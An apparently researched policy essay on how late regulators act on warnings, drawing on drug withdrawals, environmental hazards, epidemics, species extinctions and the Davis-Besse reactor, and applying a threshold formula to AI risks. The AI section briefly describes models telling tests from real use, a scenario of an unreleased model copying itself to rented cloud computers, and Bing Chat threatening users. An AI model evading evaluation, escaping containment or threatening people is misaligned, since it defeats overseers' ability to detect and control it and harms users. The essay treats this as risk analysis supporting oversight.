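Drug trials are usually too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so regulators approve a medicine and then watch for reports of harm. The strongest response to such reports is to withdraw the medicine. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The first withdrawal came a median of six years after the first published report of the reaction. For a quarter of the medicines, the gap was at least 15 years.

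The median for medicines launched after 1960 was only three years, but part of that improvement comes from how the list was compiled. A drug launched in 2005 could appear on it only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. Despite this bias towards fast withdrawals, the post-1960 drugs showed no consistent trend towards faster withdrawal after a first report. First reports did come sooner after launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no link between how early a report appeared and how quickly a withdrawal followed, so earlier detection did not by itself produce faster decisions.

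The six-year figure overstates lateness in one respect, because it counts from the first report, which may be one doctor's description of one patient. Few people would want a regulator to ban a useful medicine on that basis. Yet 71% of the medicines were withdrawn with no evidence stronger than case reports, though more of these may have accumulated since the first.

In another respect the figure understates the delay, because it measures only the time until the first country acts. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Either some regulators left harmful drugs on sale or others removed drugs worth keeping, and the list doesn't show which.

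Withdrawals are also rare, affecting fewer than 2% of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1950 and 2011. Regulators more often add a warning. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third later needed a significant safety action. Most commonly, the FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

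The share is higher for cancer drugs that reach patients early on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36, typically 2.2 years after approval, and two left the market for safety reasons. Both studies show how much regulators learn after approval, but neither shows that they acted late, because the evidence may have emerged only shortly before they acted.

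### Rofecoxib: late by a month or by four years

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how much a charge of lateness depends on the standard of evidence.

American and European regulators approved rofecoxib in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks had occurred in 0.5% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, but VIGOR could not confirm this because it had no placebo group.

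Doubts about that explanation appeared in print in 2001. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that used unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious cardiovascular events. In April 2002, rofecoxib's label gained a warning. In September 2004, the APPROVe trial showed more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on placebo after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

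Jüni and colleagues (2004) asked when the combined trials of Merck's drug rofecoxib had become convincing evidence that it raised heart-attack risk. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in date order and recalculates the pooled result each time. By the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about 2.3 times the heart-attack risk of patients in the comparison groups, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier than it did.

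That conclusion is open to objection. The pooled trials compared rofecoxib with different things, and many of the heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the total could partly reflect protection from naproxen. Jüni and colleagues checked other studies of naproxen and found too little protection to explain the gap. A harder problem is that they chose heart attacks as the outcome after heart attacks had led to the drug's withdrawal. A reviewer in 2000 would have been watching many possible harms and checking again as each trial came in, and both practices produce chance findings.

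Routine health records might also have revealed the risk. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) went back through the records of British family doctors year by year. When it compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, the risk became statistically significant three years after launch. A second method, which compared each affected patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, gave a signal after two years.

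The earlier date is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that comparing patients with their own past inflates the risk when prescribing is rising, as it usually is for a new drug. That may be why this method's estimate was nearly four times the normal risk after two years but less than twice the normal risk over the whole period. With the first method, the estimated increase was almost the same after two years (48%) as after three (46%), but it became statistically significant only when the third year added more patients. A regulator willing to act on a likely but unproven risk could have done so a year sooner.

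| Evidence that would justify withdrawal | When it existed | Time until withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| One large trial without a placebo group (VIGOR) | June 2000 | 4 years 3 months |
| Pooled trials (Jüni and colleagues) | End of 2000 | 3 years 9 months |
| British records, patients compared with their own past | May 2001 | 3 years 4 months |
| British records, patients compared with similar patients | May 2002 | 2 years 4 months |
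| A trial against placebo (APPROVe) | September 2004 | Under a month |

A label warning was also an option short of withdrawal. It came 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results, though even someone who accepted the naproxen explanation could have supported a warning in 2000.

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to all of them and estimated a potential 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events. That estimate is probably far too high, because many people took the drug only when they were in pain, while the trial's participants took it continuously for much longer.

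### Environmental hazards and the missing false alarms

The best-known collection of cases of late regulation comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its first volume, in 2001, covered the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added others, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* lists the questions that the first volume's authors were asked, beginning with when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what the authorities then did or failed to do.

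These histories help explain why warnings fail, but they can't show how often, because the editors and their advisers picked mostly cases in which a warning existed and nobody acted. PreventionWeb notes that five of the stories in the 2013 volume instead illustrate the benefits of a quick response. The editors also gave the chapters to people who had often been closely involved in the subject. They were aware of the problem of hindsight, and according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, they asked contributors in 2001 to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times". That is hard to do when contributors know how many people asbestos went on to kill.

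The obvious gap was the other kind of error, in which a government acts on a danger that turns out not to exist. In 2001 the agency invited industry to send examples and judged none of them suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, went through books and websites and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They accepted four:

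- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to strike again.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener.
- For years American regulators held back approval of food irradiation, which kills bacteria in food.

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms among 88 alleged cases does not support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". A case qualified only if a regulator had acted and later science gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. This excludes heavy-handed rules against small but real risks, which are much of what critics mean by over-regulation. About a third of the 88 did not qualify because the science was still unsettled. If all of those eventually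 proved harmless, the total could rise from four to about 33. The 88 were also a collection of complaints, so even judging each one correctly would not show what share of all precautionary measures had been unnecessary.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to the precautionary principle, made some of these points in an article on Cambridge Network. It called the confidence threshold subjective and objected that the agency had left questions about genetically modified crops open. It also complained about the treatment of the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link between that vaccine and autism, but they leave the scare out of their count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Worried parents still stopped vaccinating their children, so a false alarm can do harm even without regulation.

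### What acting too early costs

The swine flu programme is the clearest case of a precaution that killed people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, and one of them died. Every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic. Government advisers recommended vaccinating everyone, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million.

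One adviser proposed something close to a monitor-then-act regime, in which the government would make the vaccine and store it until clearer signs of a pandemic appeared. Others rejected this in private because distribution would take too long, as it had in 1957, when doctors had used only about a quarter of the vaccine by the time mass outbreaks began.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The disease had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

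The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion in illness, deaths and lost work. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about one in nine. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong even with hindsight, which suggests that a sensible threshold can still produce a false alarm.

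When regulators hold back a useful technology, the people harmed are less visible. The FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. One later estimate put the cost of food poisoning in the United States at the time at up to $5.3 billion a year, and irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry might have saved up to $50 million annually. The real loss was probably smaller, since consumers were reluctant to buy irradiated food and better hygiene could prevent some of the same illness.

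Critics make the larger claim that excessive caution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the construction of new American nuclear plants and left the country more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, mostly for financial reasons. That weakens the case against the regulators, but too much caution can still do harm, including in drug regulation. When a regulator withdraws a medicine that does more good than harm, nobody counts the patients who lose an effective treatment.

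### Emergency declarations in epidemics

Within five years, the World Health Organization (WHO) was criticised both for overreacting and for acting too late. In April 2009 it declared an international emergency within days of learning about a new H1N1 flu virus. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of overreacting.

WHO publicly reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and Liberia confirmed cases about a week later. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after its first report, when nearly 1,000 people had died. More than 11,000 had died by the time the epidemic ended. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking reviewed WHO's response in 2015 and found the delay unjustified.

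The written condition for a declaration did little to speed up the decision. The condition is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. Ebola arguably met it once the disease crossed a border in March. But the director-general decides whether to make a declaration after advice from a committee of experts, and the committee did not meet until 6 August.

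Stocking's panel proposed an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could raise the alarm without declaring a full emergency. In 2024, countries amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules behind these declarations, but added a level above the existing declaration instead. The new "pandemic emergency" covers events that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems, so it gives WHO no earlier step to take in a situation like that of March 2014.

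There have been too few declarations to calculate how often they come late. It is also hard to know how many lives an earlier one would have saved, because a declaration brings attention and advice but does not itself supply doctors or beds.

### Species that died out under observation

Delay can be measured more cleanly under the US Endangered Species Act, which gives the Fish and Wildlife Service two years to act on a petition to protect a species. *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022) measured how long species waited between petition and protection.

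| Year of petition | Species | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 49 | 5.9 years |
| 2000–2009 | 203 | 9.1 years |
| 2010–2020 | 26 | 3.0 years |

Very few species gained protection within the legal time limit. The last row makes the Service look faster than it was, because it omits species that were petitioned for in 2015 and still waiting in 2020. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* reports that the process still frequently takes a decade or more. Eberhard and colleagues suspect that a shortage of staff and money explains much of the delay, because waits were longest when there were the most petitions. Vertebrates that gained protection between 1985 and 1991 had a median population of 1,075 by then, and the later figures are not significantly better.

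In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019) count 47 species that went extinct while waiting for a decision on protection. Among the 1,747 species that did gain protection, they identify 97 that are extinct or possibly extinct. Observers last saw 42 of those before the Act existed, so faster action under it could not have saved them. Another 29 disappeared after 1973 but before gaining protection, and 26 disappeared after gaining it.

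Greenwald and colleagues also estimate that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. They work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for stronger protection. They assume that an unprotected species would face a 67% risk of extinction over a century. They multiply this risk by the number of species and the average 25 years of protection, so halving the assumed risk would halve the estimate.

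In Australia, the problem was often that nobody had planned a response. Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle (2013), in *Counting the books while the library burns*, found 34 cases worldwide in which people monitored a species until it disappeared from an area or altogether. They searched specifically for such cases, so the count doesn't show how often this happens. Only five of the 122 Australian recovery plans they examined defined a point at which a decline would trigger intervention.

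One of the five covered a bat called the Christmas Island pipistrelle. The trigger worked as written. Monitoring confirmed a steep decline, and in 2006 the government moved the bat from "endangered" to "critically endangered", but the change did not help it.

*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes what happened next. By 2006 the bat population was down more than 80% from 1994, and the scientists monitoring it urged the environment minister to have the remaining bats caught for breeding. In January 2009 they estimated that as few as 20 were left and warned that the species could be extinct by June. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species and set up an expert group. On 28 June that group also recommended capture, and the government agreed three days later. In August the rescue team found only one bat and failed to catch it. Its call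 was last recorded on 26 August.

Martin and colleagues put the delay at three years or more. They concede that the bat might have died out anyway, because nobody knew what was killing it. They add that the government could have openly decided to let the species die out and spend the money elsewhere. According to Mongabay's *Island bat goes extinct after Australian officials hesitate* (2012), Tara Martin found no sign that the government had done so.

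Martin and colleagues contrast the bat with the orange-bellied parrot. In March 2010 an analysis showed that the parrot would disappear from the wild within three to five years. Within a day, its recovery team began urgent measures, including capturing more birds. Martin and colleagues credit the team, which had existed since 1983 and had the standing to get its recommendations carried out. That is plausible, but the parrot's case was also easier, because about 170 birds already lived in captivity and keepers had been breeding them since 1986, while the bat's rescuers would have had to start from nothing.

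### What memory leaves out

All these histories are biased towards disaster, because failures produce inquiries, lawsuits and books. When a regulator acts in time, there may be no event to write about, and the action can even look like a mistake afterwards. According to edie, the European Environment Agency named the millennium bug as a possible false alarm to examine. Programmers had spent years correcting the dates in old software before 2000, and little went wrong, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked.

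The same caution applies to the usual examples from other industries, which writers choose because something went wrong. They include banks that collapsed under supervision, the corroded Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which kept flying after its first crash.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. In 1976 the evidence for a flu pandemic looked strong but was misleading. If the virus had returned, historians would probably have blamed the adviser who wanted to store the vaccine and wait.

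Lists of late withdrawals are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out harms that nobody noticed. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and add that reporting systems are especially bad at detecting common conditions such as heart attacks. Some drugs may have caused harm for decades without ever appearing on such a list.

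Researchers can correct for forgotten successes by estimating them. *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021) estimates that conservation saved 28 to 48 bird and mammal species from extinction between 1993 and 2020, while 15 died out or probably did. On those figures, people acted in time for 65% to 76% of the species that would have been lost without conservation. The estimate relies on judgements about what would have happened without intervention, and many of the rescued species are still in danger. Birds and mammals are also the animals that people watch most closely and care about most.

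### A range instead of a rate

That 65% to 76% is the closest thing in this record to a success rate, and it implies that action failed or came too late for roughly a quarter to a third of the species. It is a poor guide to drugs or AI because extinction usually takes decades, so people can miss several chances to act and still save a species, sometimes even when only 20 animals are left.

Regulators are far more often late against a stated standard. Most American species waited longer for protection than the law allows, with median waits between one and a half and four and a half times the limit. Medicines that were eventually withdrawn were typically withdrawn three to six years after the first report of harm. Part of that delay was due to reasonable doubt about weak evidence, but nobody has measured how much.

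The record supports only loose bounds on the number of false alarms. Of the 88 alleged false alarms, at least four were real under a strict definition, and the true number could be several times higher. False alarms have caused deaths as well as financial losses. Still, a regime that never acts on a mistaken warning has probably set its thresholds too high.

The evidence is strongest on how long delays last, which may matter more for frontier AI than how often regulators fail. A gap of three years between the first report of a problem and withdrawal is not unusual for a medicine. AI developers replace their most capable models several times in that period.

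## Deciding whether a risk can be left to monitoring

Before writing a trigger, a regulator needs to know whether anyone watching the hazard could act on it in time. The medical trials and the history of regulation suggest that waiting is defensible only under four conditions:

- People can see the hazard progressing before it does serious harm. In aortic stenosis, symptoms often appear too late for that.
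- The time from threshold to limit is longer than the response time. For the Christmas Island pipistrelle, the response took too long.
- The intervention still works when it comes. Surgery on a regrown rectal tumour usually does, but an order to withhold weights that are already public does not.
- Acting early has a real cost. Prostate treatment does, because of its side effects. Where early action costs almost nothing, there is nothing to gain by waiting.

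These conditions apply to each intervention separately. A regulator may have good reason to wait before banning a model, but none to wait before requiring its developer to report thefts. If a hazard is undetectable, develops too quickly or can't be stopped late, monitoring alone isn't enough. The regulator then has to act now or openly accept the risk, which can be the right choice if the danger is remote and the remedy expensive.

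Comparing the two costs means putting a figure on a disaster that has not happened. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) explains that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and that it could run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would depend heavily on the scenarios. But without any estimate, the comparison tends to favour waiting to act, because the cost of a delayed release is much easier to document.

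### How low the threshold has to be

Suppose a signal doubles every *d* months, the limit is *L* and the total response time is *R* months. If the signal crosses a threshold *T* today, it will have grown to *T* × 2^(*R*/*d*) by the time the response takes effect. That value must not exceed *L*, so:

highest safe threshold = *L* / 2^(*R*/*d*)

Take an invented signal with a limit of 100 that doubles every six months. If the response takes a year, the signal doubles twice in the meantime, so the threshold can be no higher than 25. Other combinations give these rounded values:

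| Signal doubles every | Response takes 3 months | Response takes 12 months | Response takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84 | 50 | 25 |
| 6 months | 71 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 months | 50 | 6 | 0.4 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, and a regulator can usually change only the response time. In 2024 an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, warned that legislation might take another 24 months if lawmakers waited for a model to cross a threshold. With a six-month doubling time, that delay would require a threshold of 6. A regulator that already had the powers and could use them within three months could set the threshold at 71. People who want strong evidence before the government intervenes therefore have a good reason to support giving regulators these powers early.

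A regulator can also use the formula to check whether it has waited too long. If the threshold is 25 and today's models score 10, the regulator has about eight months before it has to start responding. If slow procedures lower the threshold to 6, it should already have started.

Some signals rise by a fixed amount *g* each month instead of doubling. They need a threshold no higher than *L* − *gR*, which can be closer to *L* when growth is slow.

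Sudden growth is much harder to handle. Readings jump when a company finishes a new model, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that capabilities can emerge abruptly. Suppose the limit is 100, the threshold is 25 and the latest model scores 20. If the next model scores 120, the trigger fires only after the signal has passed the limit. To allow for a sixfold jump, the regulator has to divide the threshold by six as well, to about 4, and the model that scored 20 was already well above that. The regulator can't set a safe threshold if nobody can put an upper bound on the size of the jump.

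Testing before release helps because the company can hold a model back if its score has jumped. But it doesn't protect against harm that starts inside the company, such as theft of the weights.

A long run without accidents is also poor evidence that the limit is far away. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. The earlier successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

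### Adaptive pathways

Water planners face a similar problem when they decide how high to build dikes without knowing how fast the sea will rise. They call this deep uncertainty because nobody can say with confidence how likely each future is. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to plan for it. Planners commit to a few actions now, map the options that could follow, and decide in advance what would make them switch.

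Planners track signposts, each of which has a critical value called a trigger. An adaptation tipping point is reached when the current action stops meeting its objectives. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners have four possible replacements. Two work for the next century in every scenario, a third lasts only about five years, and the fourth works for the century in all scenarios but one. A planner could reasonably choose the fourth if it were cheaper, provided somebody watched for the bad scenario and there was time to switch.

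In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) examine how much time a switch needs. They start at the tipping point and count back the lead time, which is how long it takes to study, prepare and carry out the next action. The result is a "decision node", the last moment at which planners can choose that action and still have it working in time. The decision node expresses the same condition as the threshold formula, but as a date.

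The lead time depends partly on what is already in place. An action that builds on an earlier one can start very close to the tipping point, while one that starts from nothing needs an earlier decision. AI regulators can therefore give themselves more time to decide by hiring testers or drafting an order in advance, even if they never use the order.

The Dutch government uses the method in its Delta Programme, which protects the country from floods and water shortages. The programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts to watch for developments that would require a change of plan. When the group warned that the sea might rise faster than the programme's scenarios assumed, the government commissioned more research and, as of 2018, had not brought any construction forward. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish weak signals, which justify preparation, from strong ones, which mean a tipping point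 is likely. An AI regulator could likewise treat an ambiguous test result as a reason to shorten its response time.

Planners have used adaptive plans for the Thames Estuary and the Rhine delta, but this doesn't prove that the plans produce better decisions. A proper test would need a rival plan running in parallel. Haasnoot and colleagues instead tried their method on a model of the Rhine delta.

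The method also suits water management better than AI. Water planners can tolerate not knowing whether a tipping point will come in 40 years or 60, whereas an error of one year could use up the entire safety margin for an AI model. If the Dutch miss a tipping point, they can still build the next defence, with weaker protection until it is finished, but a regulator that misses the publication of dangerous weights cannot reverse it.

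Mengesha and colleagues apply the same school of planning to AI crises. They collect a wide range of scenarios without ranking them by likelihood, then judge what a government would need to be able to do in each. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out as useful under nearly every decision rule they tried. A government could start on both before settling how likely any particular crisis is. The pilot is only an illustration, because the researchers did the ratings themselves, covered just 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each of those at most twice.

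### The argument over waiting for evidence

Much of the dispute about AI policy is over how much evidence should come before action. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because lawmakers who pass major laws without understanding the risk may do more harm than good. It also called for an early-warning system and a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear could still agree on what to do if it did.

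Casper and colleagues reply that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. The evidence on AI is also skewed, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A regulator that waits for evidence may need information that only the companies it regulates can provide.

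Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on deploying certain models. But they think limited understanding is a reason to move quickly on the second kind, which they call process regulation, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

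They probably underestimate the burden of some of these measures. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but a thorough independent assessment takes skilled people and access to commercial secrets. Still, these burdens are much smaller than those of a ban, and several large developers have already promised to assess their models' risks. Most process rules therefore don't meet the condition that acting early must impose a significant burden, so regulators have little reason to delay them.

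That leaves a narrower disagreement about bans and other restrictions. It is reasonable to ask anyone who wants more evidence which result would be enough. Transformer suggests that people who refuse to name one may be trying to avoid regulation altogether. Some may not know, but a regulator cannot base a trigger on a demand for unspecified evidence.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are also hard to control. He says Anthropic supported only transparency rules at first because detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he worries that policy is at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic has a commercial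 interest in such rules but would also have to obey them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are less worried about the pace. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the slower pace of change in people and organisations will determine how fast society is transformed. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If they are right, a capability may appear in a test long before it has wider effects, which would leave regulators more time.

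Slow adoption gives regulators more time to deal with some harms than others. A hospital may take years to reorganise around AI, and regulators can use that time, but a criminal with access to a capable model doesn't have to wait for any institution to adopt it. Adoption can also be fast. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that safeguards are not improving as quickly.

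Kapoor and colleagues rely on resilience as well as slow adoption. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. That is sensible advice for a regulator that doubts it can keep a capability out of circulation. But resilience also takes time to build. If it takes three years to secure a water system, the work has to begin well before a trigger fires.

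Uncertainty about where the limit is doesn't necessarily make waiting unsafe at every threshold, because a regulator may still be able to give a range. The uncertainty is large. Mengesha and colleagues report that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. If a regulator thinks the limit is somewhere between 40 and 400, and expects the signal to double twice before its response takes effect, the cautious threshold is 10 and the optimistic one is 100. If current models score 5, there is still time on either assumption, but if they score 15, waiting is safe only if the limit is not near the bottom of the range.

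If the regulator can't give even a lowest plausible value, the objection holds, and no threshold can make waiting safe. But to justify an expensive restriction, the regulator also needs some reason to believe that this kind of model could cause the harm. Without that requirement, the same reasoning would have ruled out every earlier AI model, including harmless ones, because nobody knew the limit then either.

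### The test applied to four AI risks

Amodei proposes mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. These risks differ in how much a regulator can safely leave until later.

| Risk | What should not wait | What monitoring can help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Safeguards before release; protecting weights from theft | How strict the safeguards on a company's own servers should be |
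| Cyberattack | Securing critical systems; incident reporting | Who may use the most capable models |
| Loss of control | Containment and security inside the company | Little, until tests become more reliable |
| Automated AI research | Reporting on internal use; powers to intervene | When to slow or stop the research |

**Biological misuse** is only partly visible in advance. A test can measure what a model knows about dangerous pathogens, but it is harder to tell whether a beginner could use that knowledge to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In effect, those companies set the threshold for adding safeguards at the point where they could no longer show that a model was safe.

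It is sensible to set the limit early, because late intervention may not work. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, nobody can do either for copies that others have downloaded. Theft has the same effect and may go unnoticed, so the regulator might not learn that the limit has been passed. Early safeguards can obstruct legitimate biologists, but the developer can relax them later if they prove unnecessary.

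**Cyberattack** is the easiest of the four to monitor. Testers can set hacking tasks with clear results, and company investigations have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations. The first signs of danger have probably already appeared. Amodei regards Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model as proof that frontier models pose cybersecurity risks, and the intrusion at Hugging Face followed within weeks of the essay.

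After an attacker has used a model, the developer can still close the attacker's account, and defenders can repair the weakness that was exploited. Restricting the model too early seriously hinders defenders, who need the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to decide who gets access, but a poor reason to delay securing power grids or hospitals, which takes a long time and would help against human hackers anyway. Published weights remain a problem because a developer cannot cut off an attacker who runs the model privately.

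**Loss of control** is the risk least suited to monitoring. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may be little evidence of safety. Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government would have to detect this, decide which agency was responsible and have the legal power to shut the computers down. If the copies spread widely enough, recovering them could be as hopeless as recalling published weights.

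In the pilot, existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis at short notice, but were much less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could cause the whole response to fail. The sample is too small to give a reliable ranking, but whatever the ranking, a trigger tied to public release would fire too late for a model that escaped during development.

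Precautions such as restricting what a model can access inside the company must therefore be in place before the model is capable enough to need them. Stopping development would be far more expensive, and the case for it depends on how likely one thinks the danger is. A government that decides against stopping should say that it is accepting the remaining risk, since its monitoring may not reveal the danger in time.

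**Automated AI research** is more visible, but the signals conflict. Researchers have measured rapid improvement in AI systems on research tasks with answers that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. A trigger based on checkable tasks could fire well before AI can do research independently, while one based on open-ended work might fire too late.

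The growth rate may also increase as the signal rises, because better AI could speed up AI development. With a limit of 100 and a response that takes one year, the earlier threshold of 25 was just low enough if the signal doubled every six months. If the first doubling still takes six months but each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, that threshold is too high, because the signal reaches the limit after ten and a half months and stands at about 136 when the response arrives.

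A regulator can probably still intervene while this research depends on a few companies with very large computing facilities. If the weights were stolen, people beyond the regulator's reach would have the same research tools, and nobody can take back a training method once it has spread. Stopping useful research too early would forfeit its benefits, so there is a case for monitoring it first. But the threshold has to be low enough to allow for acceleration, and the regulator needs the power to act before the signal reaches it.

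## Choosing what to measure

A low threshold does not help if the signal barely changes as the danger grows. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, the heavy steel lid of the reactor. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still contained the pressurised cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. For almost two years, the plant's official safety ratings had all been green, the best of four colours.

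*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, later estimated that the lid would have failed after another 2 to 13 months of operation. The plant would then have relied on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

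### How the colour ratings worked

The ratings came from the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in April 2000 to replace a system that many considered subjective and inconsistent. Each quarter, plants report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors add their own findings. Each indicator and finding is rated green, white, yellow or red. The number and seriousness of the non-green ratings determine which of five levels of oversight a plant receives.

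NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) explains how it set the thresholds. For most indicators, NRC drew the line between green and white so that about 95% of plants would have been green on past data. It also checked that this line was reasonable on safety grounds, but a threshold set this way picks out unusual plants, so it gives little warning if the whole industry has the same problem. Where it could, NRC based the higher thresholds on models of how much a bad reading raises the chance of damage to the reactor core.

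The NRC also tried the indicators on 17 plants that it had already rated by other means. The indicators could generally separate the worst plants from the best, but did less well with those in the middle, which included Davis-Besse.

### What the indicators missed

The relevant indicator at Davis-Besse was the rate at which cooling water leaked from unknown places. Plants had to keep this below 1 gallon a minute, and the rating turned white at half that. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated the leak that caused the cavity at 0.025 gallons (about a tenth of a litre) a minute, a twentieth of the level that would have turned the rating white. Measurement was also so imprecise that the daily estimate was sometimes negative. NRC had based the 1-gallon limit on the best technology available in 1973, and a leak far below it could still destroy the lid.

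The same readings would have looked worse compared with the plant's own history. Until mid-1998, unidentified leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose as high as 0.8, mainly because of a faulty valve, whose leakage masked the leak in the lid. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, unidentified leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level. A trigger based on change would have fired, but it might not have led anyone to the lid, because most of the extra water was coming from somewhere else if FirstEnergy's estimate is right.

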